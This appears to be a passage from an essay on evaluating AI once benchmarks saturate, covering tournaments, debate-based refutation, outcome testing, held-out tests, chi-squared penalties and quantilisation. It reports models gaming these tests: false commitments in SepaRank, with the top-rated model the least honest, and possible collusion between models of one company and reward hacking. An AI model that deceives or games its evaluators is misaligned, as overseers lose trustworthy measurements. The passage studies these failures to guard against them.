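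The ratings from Henniger and Poesia's duels also broadly agree with ordinary benchmarks. This shows that a tournament can rank models that the benchmarks still separate. Once the benchmarks no longer separate the models, there is nothing to check the tournament's ranking against, so GPT-5.4's large lead over GPT-5.5 may be real or an artefact.

### Hard questions from a weaker examiner

An examiner that starts from the solution can sometimes write a question it couldn't answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) does this with sequences. For example, "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" follows the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The examiner knows the rule, so it only has to confirm that the rule produces the next terms and that no similarly simple rule predicts different ones. It would reject the letters a, b, b, c, c, because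 "the nth letter n times" continues them with c and "one a, then each letter twice" continues them with d.

The difficulty of a question comes from its rule, so nobody has to have attempted it:

difficulty in bits = cost of describing the rule + log₂(steps needed to run it)

A small language model is used to measure the complexity of the rule's wording. If the model assigns the wording a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, given the visible terms, the wording counts as 40 bits. If running the rule takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, that adds 10 bits, for a total of 50. Each further bit doubles the work of a systematic search for the rule.

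Hernández-Orallo tested twelve language models, using a reference model with 14 billion parameters. Difficulty and success correlated at −0.79, and for the strongest model, the method could certify questions across a range of about 190 bits beyond that model's reach. Unlike an Elo rating, the scale in bits has a true zero and does not depend on who else takes the test.

But the difficulty is only an upper bound, because the language model that searches for simpler rules may miss one. A question that looks very hard may then be easy for a system that finds the simpler rule. Worse, that rule may predict a different next term, and the test would mark the better answer wrong. The correlation with success can only come from questions that some models answered, so it is weak evidence about the hardest ones. Continuing sequences is also a much narrower skill than most that people want from AI.

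### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

A mathematician who couldn't confirm that a 50-page proof is correct may still be able to check one alleged error in it. Marro and colleagues build their remedy on this difference:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. If any other model finds a fault in either and the objection is upheld, the question is dropped.
2. The other models answer the question. Its author must accept each answer or name a specific error, such as a counterexample.
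3. The two models debate the alleged error for up to five turns each. Models that are not involved then vote on it, and a person decides if they are not unanimous.
4. An answer counts as correct unless an objection to it succeeds. The logistic formula then turns the results into separate ratings for answering questions and for setting them.

Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and gave 2,464 answers to them, and people spent about 90 hours judging the disputes. The models' ratings for answering correlated at 0.85 with their results on AIME 2025. Rankings barely changed when GPT-3.5, the worst of the eight at answering, replaced the human judges. This supports the claim that people can judge a specific objection to work they couldn't have done themselves.

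A successful objection shows that an answer is wrong, but an unrefuted answer may still contain an error the critic missed. Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing unrefuted answers to the same question. In about 4% of pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Among pairs of leading models the figure was at most 0.4%, and they infer that missed errors become rarer as models improve. Leading models may instead make the same mistakes, which this comparison would not detect.

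A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check in the time allowed, and if the judges agree, the answer loses. Without this rule, a model could win with impenetrable nonsense, but the rule also defeats correct answers that the model can't explain to the judges. Debate lets judges assess more difficult answers than they could if they had to follow the whole answer, but they are still limited by how well they can follow each disputed step. Debate may also be unreliable when the gap in ability is wide, since it succeeded only about half the time in the oversight games with a 400-point difference.

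### Formal proof and real outcomes

A proof assistant can check a proof without a critic, but it can't check whether the statement being proved means what people intended. The empty list that GenProg returned is provably sorted. To rule it out, a programmer has to specify that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and the proof assistant won't flag the omission if that requirement is missing. Some arguments, such as those about four-dimensional Kakeya sets, are also too difficult for present systems to formalise, and a medical diagnosis has no formal statement to prove.

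Testers can check a diagnosis by waiting to see who falls ill. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and doctors find cancer in 50 of them. Over the next year, 30 more fall ill and receive the same diagnosis.

| | Doctors' 50 cases found | Later 30 cases found | Total out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| System B | 48 | 24 | 72 |

On the day of the scan, system B seems to have raised 24 extra false alarms. A year later, it turns out to have found 50% more cancers than system A, and the testers can establish this without being able to spot those cancers on the scans themselves.

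The delay is a serious problem, because the developers may have replaced both systems by then. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. Developers also can't train on a score that arrives a year late, although they can use it to check a faster test. For diagnosis, they can avoid the wait by using old scans of patients whose later history is known, but old records can't show what would have happened under a treatment that nobody gave.

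Outcomes can mislead as well. If a doctor acts on a warning and the patient stays healthy, the warning may look like a false alarm. Some cancers would never have harmed the patient, so finding more cancers is not always better. An outcome measured after one year misses harm that takes ten years to appear. Waiting for outcomes keeps the testers' ignorance from affecting the score, but people still have to choose an outcome that represents what they want.

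### New ways to game a higher ceiling

The main objection to all these methods is that optimisation can find faults in the new test too. SepaRank already has one, because false commitments earned setters 2.4 times as much as true ones. The models still mostly committed to true answers, and in the games where they wrote programs, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned. But the highest-rated model, GPT-5.5, was also the least honest. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and added helpful comments to 92% of its programs. Those comments made its questions easier and lowered its score.

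Nobody selected models by the result of that measurement. If developers did, and each round of selection multiplied honest and false commitments in proportion to the setter's reward, the share of false ones would rise from 13% to 26%, 46% and then 67% over three rounds. Solvers would probably adapt. One model noticed that a rival's commitments were erratic and reported 0.5. If all solvers did this, false commitments would earn nothing, but the contest would then test how well models predict when a rival lies, which is not what most people mean by intelligence.

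Models might also cooperate, for example by setting questions that only models from the same company can answer. Henniger and Poesia looked for an advantage of this kind and found none. But their models had not been trained to win the tournament, and a company whose reputation depended on the ranking would have a reason to train its models to win.

### Held-out and rotating tests

Designers who have no better test can at least keep one test out of the optimisation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the source of a model's training reward need not determine how people test the model. Developers can train a model on rewards from another model and still test it on mathematics problems written by people. The paper also recommends reporting results for easy and hard questions separately, since a single average can hide that a model has improved only at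 routine algebra.

A held-out test reveals gaming only if the same trick doesn't work on it. A second set of questions from the same source will expose a model that has memorised the first set, but not one that has learned to please the markers, if the same people mark both. A held-out test with the same ceiling as the test used for selection also won't show whether the trait is still improving.

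A held-out test also becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between versions, because the version with the highest score has usually benefited from chance. This is called the optimiser's curse. If developers compare 20 equally good versions on a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

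Rotating the tests slows selection for tricks that exploit a fault in one test, but not for tricks that exploit a fault they all share. If designers rotate through five tests, using one per round, a trick that works on only one of them helps a candidate in one round out of five, while a trick that works on all five, such as sounding confident, helps in every round. Rotation also doesn't remove a shared upper limit on the ability the tests can measure.

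If a held-out test still measures the trait, designers can also stop early by keeping the version from just before scores on that test began to fall. Unlike the formal stopping rule, this doesn't require them to estimate an angle between proxy and true reward.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers without such a test can limit how far a system moves from behaviour they already trust. The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to do this, but a few answers with enormous errors can get past it. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead:

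χ² = sum over all answers *y* of π(y)²/π₀(y), minus 1

Here π₀ is the trusted policy and π the new one. Suppose the trusted policy gives a particular answer once in a million times and the new one gives it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger than the KL penalty for answers that the trusted policy almost never gives.

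Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the trusted policy's behaviour. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy. People only need to estimate *r* for work of the trusted policy, which they may still be able to judge. The bound then limits how much harm the proxy's errors can do as the system moves away from it.

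The guarantee is weak, however. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the new policy draws at random from the top 10% of the trusted policy's answers. The proxy gain is 1.75 and χ² is 9, so the true reward is certain to rise only if *r* is above about 0.81. For the top 1%, the proxy gain is 2.67 and χ² is 99, so *r* must be above about 0.96. Practical results may be much better than this worst case. In four realistic settings, including RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty limited reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty.

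### Sampling from the top instead of taking the maximum

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designers choose a trusted distribution of actions, such as the code changes that competent programmers make, rank the actions by the proxy, and choose a fraction *q*. The system then picks at random from the top *q* of the distribution, whereas a maximiser would take the highest-ranked action.

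No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. For any kind of cost that can't be negative, including costs nobody has thought of, this gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

Suppose one in 10,000 changes written by programmers destroys data worth $20,000, an average cost of $2 per change. A system that samples from the top-scoring 1% of these changes has an average cost of at most $200 per change. It reaches this limit only if every destructive change is in the top 1%, in which case one in 100 of the system's choices is destructive. If a destructive change has the highest score, a maximiser chooses it every time, at a cost of $20,000 each. Taylor shows that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

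The method also works in the earlier example, where one candidate in 10,000 exploited a bug worth 100 points. With a cut-off of 5, nearly all the selected candidates exploited the bug. Sampling from the top 1% picks a candidate that exploited it only 1% of the time, and the average trait of the chosen candidates is about 2.6.

Sampling from the top 1% of a trusted distribution can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so safety depends on how rare harmful actions are in that distribution. A disastrous action with a probability of one in a million could rise to one in 10,000, which may be too often. Designers usually have to train a model to imitate the people they trust, and its rare mistakes may be worse than theirs. The bound also weakens if the system makes many choices in a row. If it samples from the top 1% at each of ten steps, a particular harmful sequence could become 100¹⁰ times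 as likely. To keep the factor at 100, the system has to choose among whole plans.

### What cautious developers give up

Developers who limit optimisation may lose to competitors who don't. Suppose one company samples from the top 1% of its model's answers, which on average score 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. A rival with the same model takes the best of a million answers, which scores about 4.9 above it. Customers who see only the test scores will choose the rival even if its answers are worse, so the market selects companies by the same score that the first company chose not to maximise.

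*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models why companies would deploy AI work that nobody has verified. In the model, the cost of automating work falls with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time. Eventually even companies that aren't reckless find it rational to deploy unverified work, because they keep the gains and others bear much of the risk. The paper proposes liability rules that make companies pay for the harm, and public investment in verification. It does not measure what companies actually do.

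How much ability a cautious company gives up depends on what further optimisation would have achieved. If the test has reached its ceiling and only better gaming of the test still raises the score, the company loses sales but no ability. It loses much more if the trusted policy almost never produces the best work. For example, AlphaGo's developers put the chance that a human player would have chosen Move 37 at one in 10,000. A system that sampled from the top 1% of human moves would have played it at most one time in 100.
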